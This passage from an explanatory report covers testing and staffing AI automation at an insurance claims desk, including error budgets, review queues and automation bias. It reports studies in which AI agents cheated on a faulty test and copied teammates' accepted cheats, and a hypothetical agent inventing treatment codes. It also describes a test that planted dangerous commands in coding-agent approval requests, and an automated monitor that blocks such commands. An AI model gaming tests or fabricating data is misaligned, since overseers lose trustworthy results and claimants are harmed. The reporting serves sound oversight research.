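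Which of these happens depends on the mix of payments and on the accuracy of the AI's scores. To find out, the desk has to have experts check a sample of the results that the threshold would release and count the errors. It should require these results to meet the budgeted error rate on their own, rather than rely on reviewers to achieve a lower rate on the rest.

### How many cases a test needs

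Suppose the AI's true error rate is exactly equal to the budget. The chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − budget)ⁿ. Once that chance is below 5%, an error-free test supports the budget with 95% confidence, because an AI that exceeds the budget would rarely manage such a run. The desk therefore needs

number of cases = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − budget)

which is roughly 3 divided by the budget. That comes to 149 cases for class A, 598 for class B and 5,990 for class C. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, applies the same formula to software that reads invoices and bank statements, and gets 2,995 cases for a limit of 0.1%. Better statistics won't bring the number down. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection, explains that the formula is a minimum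 for any test that has to work whatever the pattern of errors.

Errors in the sample raise the number quickly.

| Errors found in the test | Class A (2%) | Class B (0.5%) | Class C (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 598 | 5,990 |
| 1 | 236 | 947 | 9,486 |
| 2 | 313 | 1,258 | 12,590 |
| 3 | 386 | 1,549 | 15,505 |

At 200 refusals a month, even an error-free test of class C would take about 30 months and cost $144,000 in reviews. The insurer would probably have replaced the AI model long before the test ended, so a person keeps deciding these cases.

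A shorter test of class C would prove very little. An AI whose error rate exactly matched the budget would get through a month of 200 refusals without an error 90% of the time, and one with twice that rate would do so 82% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that, in general, a clean result from a test of a given size provides less information when the error is rarer.

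The numbers in the table are enough to reject a bad AI, but a good one may fail too. If the AI's true error rate on the payments to be released were 0.2%, well within the class B budget, it would still process 598 payments without an error only 30% of the time. A fairer test uses about 2,370 payments and allows up to six errors. That AI would pass about 80% of the time, and an AI at the 0.5% limit would pass no more than 5% of the time.

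The manager has to choose the size of the test beforehand. If the manager starts with 598 payments, extends the test to 947 after one error, and extends it again to 1,258 after a second, the probability of passing an AI whose error rate is exactly at the limit rises from 5% to about 9%, because each extension gives the AI another chance to pass. Lonkar also rules out loosening a threshold after seeing the errors in the test.

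### Testing many thresholds at once

A desk usually wants to compare several thresholds and keep the one that releases the most. If it tests 20 unsafe thresholds, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. *Learn then Test* (2021) deals with this by testing each setting separately and correcting for the number of tests.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, build on that approach with a six-step method for organisations that buy an AI system and have no checked results from it yet. In the systems they study, one AI model drafts an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and comments on it. The first model can then revise its answer.

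1. The organisation lists its candidate rules. Each rule combines a score threshold with a maximum number of attempts.
2. It runs pilot tasks and gives each one a threshold at random. The AI works on a task until an answer reaches the threshold or the attempts run out.
3. An expert judges every answer that reached its threshold, since these are the answers the AI would release. Tasks without such an answer need no judgement, but they count when the organisation estimates the automation rate.
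4. For each rule, the organisation computes a p-value. This is the probability of seeing so few errors if the rule's true error rate were equal to the tolerance.
5. It approves the rules whose p-values are low enough after a correction for the number of rules.
6. It uses the approved rule with the highest estimated automation rate. If no rule passes, every task goes to a person.

Suppose the tolerance is a 5% error rate, and experts find 3 errors in 200 answers that a rule would release. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding 3 or fewer errors would be 0.9%. This is the p-value, calculated from the binomial distribution.

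Whether a p-value of 0.9% is low enough depends on the correction for testing many rules. Cho and Sun tested three thresholds with limits of one to ten attempts, which makes 30 rules, and accepted a 10% risk of approving at least one bad rule. They divided that 10% among the rules, giving 1.1% to each rule that allows all ten attempts and about 0.25% to each of the others. A ten-attempt rule with a p-value of 0.9% therefore passes. When a rule passes, its portion is divided among the remaining rules, which makes their tests slightly easier to pass.

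The random thresholds save expert time. If an answer passes on the second attempt, an expert judges it once, and that judgement counts for every rule that has the same threshold and allows at least two attempts. The test guarantees a probability of at least 90% that the chosen rule's error rate is within the tolerance. This guarantee holds however the AI works, and even if the verifier's scores are meaningless.

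### What happened on financial questions

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with GPT-5.4 mini as the drafter and GPT-6 Luna as the verifier. Revision raised accuracy from 53.6% on the first attempt to 88.7% on the tenth, but the 11.3% error rate was still more than twice the 5% tolerance. They repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of expert judgements and measured the results on 1,000 questions they had set aside. They compared the method with simple rules that release an answer after several high scores in a row.

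| Rule | Automation rate | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun's method, 1,000 judgements | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 judgements | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 judgements | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 judgements | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores in a row of 0.90 or more | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of 0.95 or more | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.30% | 0% |

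The figures of 2.50% and 24.17% are averages over the 30 repeats. In each repeat, the method approved either nothing or one rule, which requires one perfect score within ten attempts and automates 25% of the questions. It approved that rule in three repeats with 1,000 judgements and in 29 repeats with 5,000. The AI was equally good throughout, but the additional judgements made it more likely that the organisation could prove it.

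At the claims desk's price of $8 a review, 5,000 judgements would cost $40,000. Releasing a quarter of the class B payments would save $3,600 a month, so the test would pay for itself in about 11 months. Class B's error budget is also much stricter, at a tenth of this study's 5% tolerance.

The results were worse on 1,676 harder questions, most of which take at least three calculation steps. With a threshold of 0.90, allowing a second attempt raised the automation rate from 31.71% to 62.87% and the error rate from 13.46% to 14.44%. An office that tracked only the automation rate would have considered this a great success and missed the high error rate. The rule that required a perfect score within ten attempts had an error rate of 1.48%, well within the tolerance, but the method never approved it at 5%, even with 800 judgements.

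That failure came from a lack of evidence. The strict rule would have needed at least 88 judged answers of its own with no errors, but the experts spent most of their time on the two looser thresholds, which pass far more answers. A desk that can get only a few hundred judgements should test one or two thresholds.

### Why a narrow margin is expensive

The number of judgements needed depends mostly on the margin between the AI's true error rate and the tolerance. Cho and Sun prove that halving the margin takes about four times as many judgements. This is because random variation in a measured error rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. In their simulations, a margin of five percentage points needed 600 judgements and a margin of one point needed 16,300.

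They also prove a lower bound, which means this relationship holds for every method, even if the organisation runs the AI as often as it likes and picks the most informative answers for its experts to check. More runs show how often answers pass the verifier, but not whether they are right.

Class A has this problem because its error rate of 1.5% is only half a percentage point below the 2% budget. A test that gives this AI an 80% chance of passing needs about 4,400 record changes and costs about $35,000, more than a year's losses from class A errors. If the AI's error rate were 1%, about 1,000 record changes would be enough.

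The manager could reasonably accept weaker proof for class A. A test of about 650 cases, costing $5,200, could show that the error rate is below 3%. Even at 3%, errors in class A would cost only $1,600 a month more than its budget allows. Weaker proof would be a poor choice for class C, where each additional error costs $20,000 and affects a patient.

### When a test result stops applying

Kaur says a test can be relied on only if it is large enough, its cases resemble the live ones, and success on them carries over to cases that were not in the test. Cho and Sun's guarantee likewise covers only tasks of the same kind as the pilot tasks, handled by the same models with the same settings. If the insurer changes the model, the instructions, the threshold or the software that reads the forms, the old result no longer applies and the desk has to test again. It also has to test again if the claims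 change, for example because the insurer starts to cover dental work.

**Wrong labels.** The guarantee also assumes that the experts' labels are correct. If the desk used ordinary reviewers who catch 75% of errors, an AI with a true error rate of 0.6% would appear to have a rate of 0.45% and could pass a test it should fail. Lonkar recommends having two people label each critical item independently, with "ambiguous" as a third option when the document doesn't settle the matter. The advice is sound, though his paper is a proposal with no data.

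Cho and Sun created their own labels by grading the answers against a published answer key rather than collecting them from experts at work. They corrected the grading with help from an AI tool and dropped 377 questions whose right answer they couldn't establish, whereas an insurer can't drop claims it finds unclear.

**Related cases.** The formulas treat every case as independent, but ten payments to the same clinic may all be right or wrong for the same reason. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, encountered this problem with AI models that judge the work of AI agents. In one dataset, agents tried each task eight times, and the attempts at a task mostly succeeded or failed together. Under a standard calculation that ignored this, 98% of the judgements qualified for automation. When they redrew the sample by whole tasks, the error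 rate exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time, although the calculation was supposed to keep this to at most 5%.

A rough correction for similarity within groups divides the number of cases by 1 + (cases per group − 1) × correlation. If the 598 test payments came in groups of ten from the same clinics, with a correlation of 0.2, they would give about as much information as 214 independent payments. The desk should therefore draw its sample from as many clinics and weeks as it can.

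An AI agent that passes a test alone may behave differently alongside others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule against cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

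Catching a cheat didn't always stop later agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. The effect also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat himself, so the percentages are weak evidence about claims work. But a similar failure could happen there. Suppose the insurer's software accepts any claim that has a treatment code, and one agent invents a plausible code for an invoice that lacks one. Other agents that consult its accepted files may start to do the same. Testing each agent alone would miss this, so the desk should test them together, with the shared files they will use in service.

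### Starting in stages

**Shadow running** means that the AI processes live claims while clerks decide every claim without seeing its results. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists uses for silent trials that include choosing risk thresholds and checking whether the system fits into daily work. Shadow running can also reveal practical problems that a test on old files would miss, such as documents that arrive late or incomplete.

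Shadow running is also the cheapest time to test a threshold, because the desk is already paying clerks to decide the same payments independently. If clerks get 5% of payments wrong and the AI 0.2%, a test of 2,370 payments would produce about 120 disagreements. A second clerk could settle those in 20 hours for about $1,000, whereas a separate expert review of the whole sample would cost about $19,000. Comparing the clerks' decisions with the AI's misses errors that both make, so an expert should still recheck a sample of the payments on which they agree.

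The desk should write down its sample size and pass mark before the test starts, because it can't rely on an accepted standard. A global review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found huge differences in how silent trials of medical AI work and what they measure.

**Full review.** Staff now see the AI's results and check each one before it takes effect. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that shadow running can't show how people respond to the AI's answers. The desk therefore needs this stage to measure how long reviews take and how many errors reviewers catch.

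**Partial release.** The desk then releases a small share of the results that passed the test. In class B, it could release a random tenth of the 900 least doubtful payments, or 90 a month, and keep reviewing the other 810. Because the choice is random, the error rate among the reviewed payments is a good estimate of the rate among the released ones. If that rate suddenly rose to 5%, four or five wrong payments would be released, about half the monthly budget, while the reviewed payments would contain about 40 errors. Reviewers should notice the jump within days. If nothing goes wrong, the desk can raise the share step by step. Lonkar adds that the desk should be able to return to the last approved version at any time.

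Class A can reach partial release within a few months. Class B has to stay at full review for now, because the AI gets 1.3% of even its least doubtful payments wrong, and a test of 598 of them would turn up about eight errors. In class C, the AI can shadow the clerks indefinitely, but even a full year with 2,400 refusals and no errors would show only that the error rate is probably below 0.125%, two and a half times the budget.

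## Measuring and staffing the checking work

The staged start assumes reviewers have time for every case they receive. If they don't, cases pile up or reviewers hurry, and the catch rate the desk measured during full review no longer applies. Before adopting a threshold, the desk therefore has to work out how many hours of checking it creates and how many people that takes.

### Counting the hours

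Most of the verification load is the number of reviews multiplied by the minutes each one takes. The desk should record both by class, because an overall average can hide large differences. The German radiologists spent about six times as long on scans with an alert as on scans tagged normal. The desk then adds the time spent on audits and rework, such as second readings and corrections. It should also track how many reviews it does for each released result and how long cases wait before a reviewer opens them.

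Suppose the AI has improved enough for class B to pass its test, and the desk now releases 1,260 of the 1,800 payments. In class A, fixed triggers such as missing documents send 160 record changes to reviewers.

| Work in a month | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A escalations | 160 | 10 | 27 |
| Class B escalations | 540 | 10 | 90 |
| Class C decisions | 200 | 30 | 100 |
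| Audits | 300 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 1,200 | | 267 |

The desk has three reviewers. After meetings, training and leave, each has 120 hours a month for checking, and reviews take up 74% of their combined checking time. They do 900 reviews while the desk releases 9,100 results, or about one review for every ten releases.

If class B escalations double to 1,080, the load rises to 357 hours and the reviewers are 99% busy. The automation rate falls only from 91% to 86%, so a manager who watches that rate alone would not see that the reviewers have lost almost all their spare time. The table also leaves out rework. The class C arrangement requires second readings of 20 refusals, which take another 10 hours and would push the busier month's load above the 360 hours available.

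The load is heaviest when an insurer first installs the AI, so that is the worst time to cut staff. Until class B passes its test, its checks alone take 317 hours a month, and the desk's total is about 504 hours, which would keep five reviewers 84% busy.

The desk should take review times from its software, because people judge their own time badly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The researchers found from labelled screen recordings that programmers with AI spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

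That trial is now old, and METR (2026), the research organisation that ran it, thinks later tools probably do speed programmers up. Its follow-up data are weak because many programmers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI. Some also had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Claims software has a similar weakness, because a clerk may have one file open while on the telephone about another.

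### Checks that save time and checks that repeat the work

Some results are much quicker to check than to produce. According to *Research with AI Agents* (2026), efficiency gains are greatest where software can do the checking, which leaves people to decide whether the test measures the right thing. The paper compares this to a laboratory analyser, which staff validate against reference samples and then use without rechecking every reading. They can skip the rechecks because the analyser always does the same task. At the claims desk, software can confirm that an invoice adds up and that the policy was in force on the day of treatment.

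Other checks amount to doing the work again. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing a 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer first has to reconstruct the author's reasoning. Likewise, judging whether a statistical method suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the method. The paper doesn't measure this, but its argument describes class C well. To tell whether a refusal is right, a clerk has to read the medical records and look for exceptions, which is most of the work of deciding.

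Leaving audits and rework aside, the saving on an average case is

minutes saved = minutes to do the case by hand − share of cases reviewed × minutes per review

In class B, a clerk who works out a doubtful payment before seeing the AI's figure takes ten minutes, the same as without AI. The desk therefore saves time only on the payments it releases without review. It saves an average of seven minutes per payment when it reviews 30% of them, and four minutes when it reviews 60%.

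Faster checks can save as much time as more releases. If the AI linked every figure in its draft to the relevant invoice line, and a check then took three minutes, reviewing all 1,800 payments would take 90 hours, the same as 540 ten-minute reviews. But clerks would see the AI's answer first, so the desk would have to measure the catch rate again before relying on the shorter check.

### What happened to code review

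Software companies have more experience of this problem than insurers because AI now writes much of their code. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests at one company, which had set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

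| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

The company's overall waiting times were misleading on their own. He and colleagues measured the time from first work to completion that the slowest tenth of pull requests exceeded. For all pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those that received a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the growth. The overall figure improved because more pull requests skipped careful review. An insurer should therefore report waiting times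 together with the share of cases that reviewers examined.

The lighter review did no visible harm, since the share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat, but that measure misses many defects. Perhaps much of the earlier review was unnecessary, in which case releasing those changes was reasonable. But the company began reviewing less as the queue grew, largely without deciding to, and He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without a human review.

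Surveys suggest that the strain is common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 programmers at a large software company, who typically spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Among those asked about thoroughness, 47% said they fell short of the review they wanted to do more often than they had before AI, and 19% said less often. Using AI to help with reviews was not associated with less difficulty. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those under strain may have been more willing to answer.

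In smaller surveys, some programmers found that checking used up the time they had saved. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) analysed 67 answers about how people lost time when they used coding agents, and 18% mentioned checking the output. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) found a moderate shift over time towards checking, though some participants said they had become less careful.

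The programmers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated it helpful to shift checking back to the author of a change, for example by having the author fix the faults an AI reviewer finds before a colleague sees the change. The claims desk can similarly have software confirm that the invoice is present and legible before escalating a payment, so that a clerk doesn't spend ten minutes discovering that a page is missing.

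### Why a nearly full queue gets so long

Reviewers who are busy 99% of the time have enough time, on average, to finish all the work, but cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. Reviewers can't save unused time from a quiet hour for later, and they can clear the backlog from a busy hour only in their spare time.

The simplest model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that vary at random around an average. Let b be the share of time the reviewer is busy and w the average wait, measured in review times. Each case spends w + 1 review times at the desk, first waiting and then under review. On average, b new cases arrive per review time, so a new case finds b × (w + 1) others ahead of it. It waits one review time for each of them, so w = b × (w + 1), which gives

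average wait = b / (1 − b) review times

When a reviewer is already busy, halving their spare time roughly doubles the wait, because the formula divides by spare time. The average wait is shorter when several reviewers share a queue, since each case goes to whoever is free first, but it still rises steeply as their spare time shrinks.

| Share of time busy | Average wait with one reviewer | With three reviewers sharing a queue |
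|---|---|---|
| 74% | 2.8 review times | 0.7 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 19 | 6.0 |
| 99% | 99 | 33 |

With three reviewers at the claims desk, the average wait is about 9 minutes when they are busy 74% of the time and about 7 working hours when they are busy 99% of the time.

Even that average assumes a long period without disruption. Suppose one reviewer is ill for a week. At 74% busy, the other two fall about 7 hours behind, and the team catches up within two days of the reviewer's return. At 99% busy, they fall 29 hours behind, and with only 3.3 spare hours a month, the team needs almost nine months to catch up. Another illness or busy week will come long before then, so in practice the queue grows without limit.

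*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, uses Erlang C, the formula for several reviewers, to test whether human oversight works. If the expected wait is longer than the period in which an action can still be easily undone, escalation comes too late. For example, a clerk who can recall a payment only on the day it goes out can't do so if reports of mistakes wait seven working hours. The framework therefore requires designers to set the escalation rule and the number of staff together.

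### When the doubts arrive together

These formulas assume that cases arrive independently, but an AI can become unsure about many cases at once for the same reason. This seems to have happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". A backlog formed, and slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area.

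This is the company's own account, and it doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the waits. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed how often their remote staff step in. Waymo (2026) did disclose that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. If every car needed an average of one minute of help an hour, a figure invented for illustration, the assistants would be busy 71% of the time. At 1.4 minutes, they would have no spare time.

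Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He said driverless cars generally stop and request help when uncertain. One stopped car may be safe, but many can block a street, so waiting for help may not be a suitable default when many cases are waiting at once.

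Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Reducing requests by addressing the cause of the uncertainty is better than accepting more doubtful decisions because staff are busy. The claims desk could face a similar problem if a large hospital changed its invoice layout and 300 payments went to reviewers in one day. Those reviews would take 50 hours, and because the team is already busy 74% of the time, it has less than 5 spare hours a day, so the backlog would last more than two weeks. But if a clerk checked the new layout once and someone corrected the AI's instructions, the AI could process the payments again and many would no longer need a review.

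### Letting the threshold move with the queue

The class B threshold of 2% treats a review as costing $8 at any time. When there is a queue, each additional case also delays the cases behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, add that delay to the cost of a review. In their model, the system should escalate when

expected loss from release > cost of a review + cost of the delay it adds

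If adding a payment to the queue causes $12 worth of delay, escalating it costs $20 in total and the threshold rises to 20/400, or 5%. Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold rises as the queue lengthens, because the cost of delay also grows.

A less reliable AI makes each release riskier, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But it will probably also lead to more escalations in future, which makes reviewers' time more valuable and is a reason to raise the threshold. Wang and Rachev show that the threshold should fall if the first effect is stronger, and they assume that it is stronger when errors are far worse than delays.

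They also prove that above a certain load, no rule can both meet the safety limit and keep the queue stable. At the claims desk, other work takes 10,600 of the reviewers' 21,600 minutes a month, which leaves time for at most 1,100 class B reviews. If the error budget requires more, the desk must either exceed the budget or let the queue grow, whatever threshold it chooses. The only remedies in the model are more staff and fewer incoming cases.

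All of this is theoretical and assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, however busy they are. The only test is a simulation of content moderation, in which a threshold that adjusted to both the queue and reliability had a 55% lower total cost than a fixed one. The fixed threshold was probably poorly chosen, because it left the queue almost empty while the rate of severe errors reached 41%. A threshold that adjusted only to the queue is a more useful comparison. Adjusting to reliability as well lowered the total cost by only 4%, but cut the rate of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%.

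Raising the threshold when staff are busy releases riskier cases, but the error budget stays the same. If the desk raised its threshold enough to release the 540 additional payments in the busier month, and these had an average error rate of 3%, about 16 would be wrong, against a budget of 9 for the whole class. The queue may also be long because the AI is getting worse. A desk that reacts only to the queue's length would then release more results just when they are less reliable, and it may not discover the decline in accuracy until later.

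However, a fixed threshold doesn't prevent reviewers from skipping checks. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who glance at each AI draft to decide whether it needs a proper check. As the queue grows, their time becomes more valuable and they check fewer drafts, so the threshold they apply rises without any manager changing it. The unexplained approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied fit this prediction. An official rule for raising the threshold is at least visible, and it can have a ceiling. The desk could let the class B threshold rise only to a value that has passed its own test against the error budget, and only after someone has found out why the queue is long.

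### Other ways to handle a full queue

The most direct alternative is reserve staff. At the desk's rate of $48 an hour, a fourth reviewer costs $5,760 a month, as much as 14 wrong payments, and would bring the busier month back to 74%. A cheaper reserve is a few trained clerks whose normal work, such as updating guidance, can wait. They move to reviews when the queue passes an agreed length.

Slowing intake also works. An insurer can't turn away customers' claims, but it can postpone optional additions, such as the 600 monthly payments from a company it has taken over. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI output where mistakes are very serious, limits review hours per period so that reviewers can stay thorough. According to the paper, the backlog can still grow without limit unless the organisation also controls how much work comes in.

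Cases that have to wait for review need a safe waiting state. *SARC* requires that an action not go ahead if nobody can review it in time. For a record change, this means keeping the old record a little longer. But delaying a decision on medical cover can harm a patient as much as refusing it, because the hospital may not treat someone without confirmed cover. The insurer could instead grant provisional cover for urgent treatment until a clerk decides. Under the earlier assumptions, wrongly refusing cover costs $20,000, compared with $2,000 for wrongly granting it.

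Class C should have no relaxation, so a person decides every refusal however long the queue is. The desk can also put these cases at the front. They take up only 28% of the reviewers' time, so a refusal would usually wait only until the next reviewer finishes a case. Payments would then wait longer, which is better than making refusals wait.

Audits need protection too. They are the easiest work to postpone because no customer is waiting for them. Dropping them would free 50 hours a month, but the desk would lose its estimate of escaped errors just when it was most likely to be making more of them.

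### Sending people only part of a case

The desk could also shorten reviews by asking people only about the parts of a case where their judgement adds most. *When Should Humans Step In* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. An AI scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A statistical model then combined these scores with human judgements on a few of the aspects to predict the reviewers' average score out of 10.

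Predictions from GPT-5-mini's scores alone were off by about 0.70 points on average. Human judgements on all ten aspects reduced the average error to 0.481. GPT-5-mini's scores combined with human judgements on only three aspects did as well, at 0.475. Two other AI models came close to their full human benchmarks.

Tan and colleagues chose the aspects by considering how much people's judgements vary in ways that the AI's scores don't predict, and how much that variation matters to the outcome. The size of the AI's error is a poor guide, because if an AI rates every paper's clarity two points too high, the model can subtract two. But if the AI gives almost every paper the same score for evidence, only a person can distinguish the strong papers from the weak ones. Choosing the aspects where the AI and people were likely to disagree most gave clearly worse predictions. The best three aspects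 for every paper were the evidence for its claims, its originality and its significance.

The study used human judgements that another AI extracted from old reviews, so it didn't test how people work when they judge only three aspects. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, since a reviewer still has to read the whole paper. Reading would also limit the time saved at the claims desk. If reading the file takes six of the ten minutes in a class B review, cutting the remaining four minutes of judgement by 70% saves less than three minutes. Over 540 payments, that comes to about 25 hours a month.

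The method can also miss rare but important aspects. It never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend a list of aspects that people always judge, plus full reviews of a random sample. For class B payments, clerks might always check whether the money is going to the right person and whether a policy exception applies, and leave the arithmetic to software. For refusals of cover, a clerk should still judge the whole case, because a rare exception that the method would miss may entitle the patient to treatment.

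## Keeping reviewers able to catch errors

A review prevents an error only if the reviewer notices it, so sending more cases to review does not prevent the errors that reviewers miss.

Before the AI improved, it made 72 errors a month in class B. Suppose that the desk escalates the 810 most doubtful payments, which contain 80% of those errors, and that training has raised reviewers' catch rate from 75% to 85%. Reviewers then see about 58 errors and miss 8.6 of them. Another 14.4 take effect without a review, so 23 errors escape, which exceeds the budget of 9.

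| Class B | Never reviewed | Reviewed and missed | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810 payments reviewed | 14.4 | 8.6 | 23.0 |
| All 1,800 payments reviewed | 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 810 payments reviewed, AI error rate cut from 4% to 1.5% | 5.4 | 3.2 | 8.6 |

Reviewing the other 990 payments takes 165 more hours a month, and the desk still misses its error budget, so it needs a better AI or a higher catch rate. An AI with an error rate of 1.5% makes 27 errors a month, and the desk meets its budget without additional reviews.

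But that result depends on reviewers still catching 85% of the errors, and errors would exceed the budget if they caught less than 83%. About one in 14 escalated payments is wrong with the original AI, compared with one in 38 with the better AI. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when they seldom find one.

### A planted command

Programmers who use AI agents review far more often than claims clerks do, and in a large test they caught a very small share of errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most of these requests with a separate AI model that allows or blocks commands automatically. Anthropic published a comparison of user approval and the automated check.

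A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. That drop of two thirds is large, but each tester met only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have worked differently from the rest.

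In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single step, but they reject 39% of the whole plans it presents. Attention doesn't explain all of that gap, since programmers may reject a safe plan because another approach seems better. Still, the gap does show that the same users are willing to say no when a request gives them something to judge.

The automated check still leaves some decisions to people. When it blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is at the screen, the process ends instead, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The fallback is sensible, but it calls on people when something has already gone wrong and they haven't been following the work, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about.

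The 13.6% and 89% figures may not hold for people and software in general. Anthropic sells the product it tested. The testers were not risking their own projects, and might have read the requests more carefully if they had been. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often harder to recognise. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

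Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the sample excluded unflagged sessions, an AI model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

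### Why people miss errors

Reviewers can miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes an experiment in which researchers set up software to give some wrong assessments of mammograms. When the software was right, the people reading the mammograms were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers were misled much less often than the others, but their accuracy still fell to 45.5%, compared with 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

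People can also be misled when the software doesn't flag a problem. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 volunteers to look for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. A simulated aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and also 90 healthy images. Overall, volunteers missed more of the cancers that the aid hadn't flagged. They did worse when the aid put a message on every image, including "cancer absent" or "cancer not likely", than when it commented only on suspicious ones. The volunteers weren't radiologists, and cancer is much rarer in real screening. But the result is a reason to show messages on the claims desk's screens only where the software has found a problem, and to leave out green ticks and "looks correct" labels.

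Attention also fades with time. Studies Bainbridge cited found that even motivated people are poor at vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They conclude that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

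People are more likely to miss targets when they are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect can be much stronger for very rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

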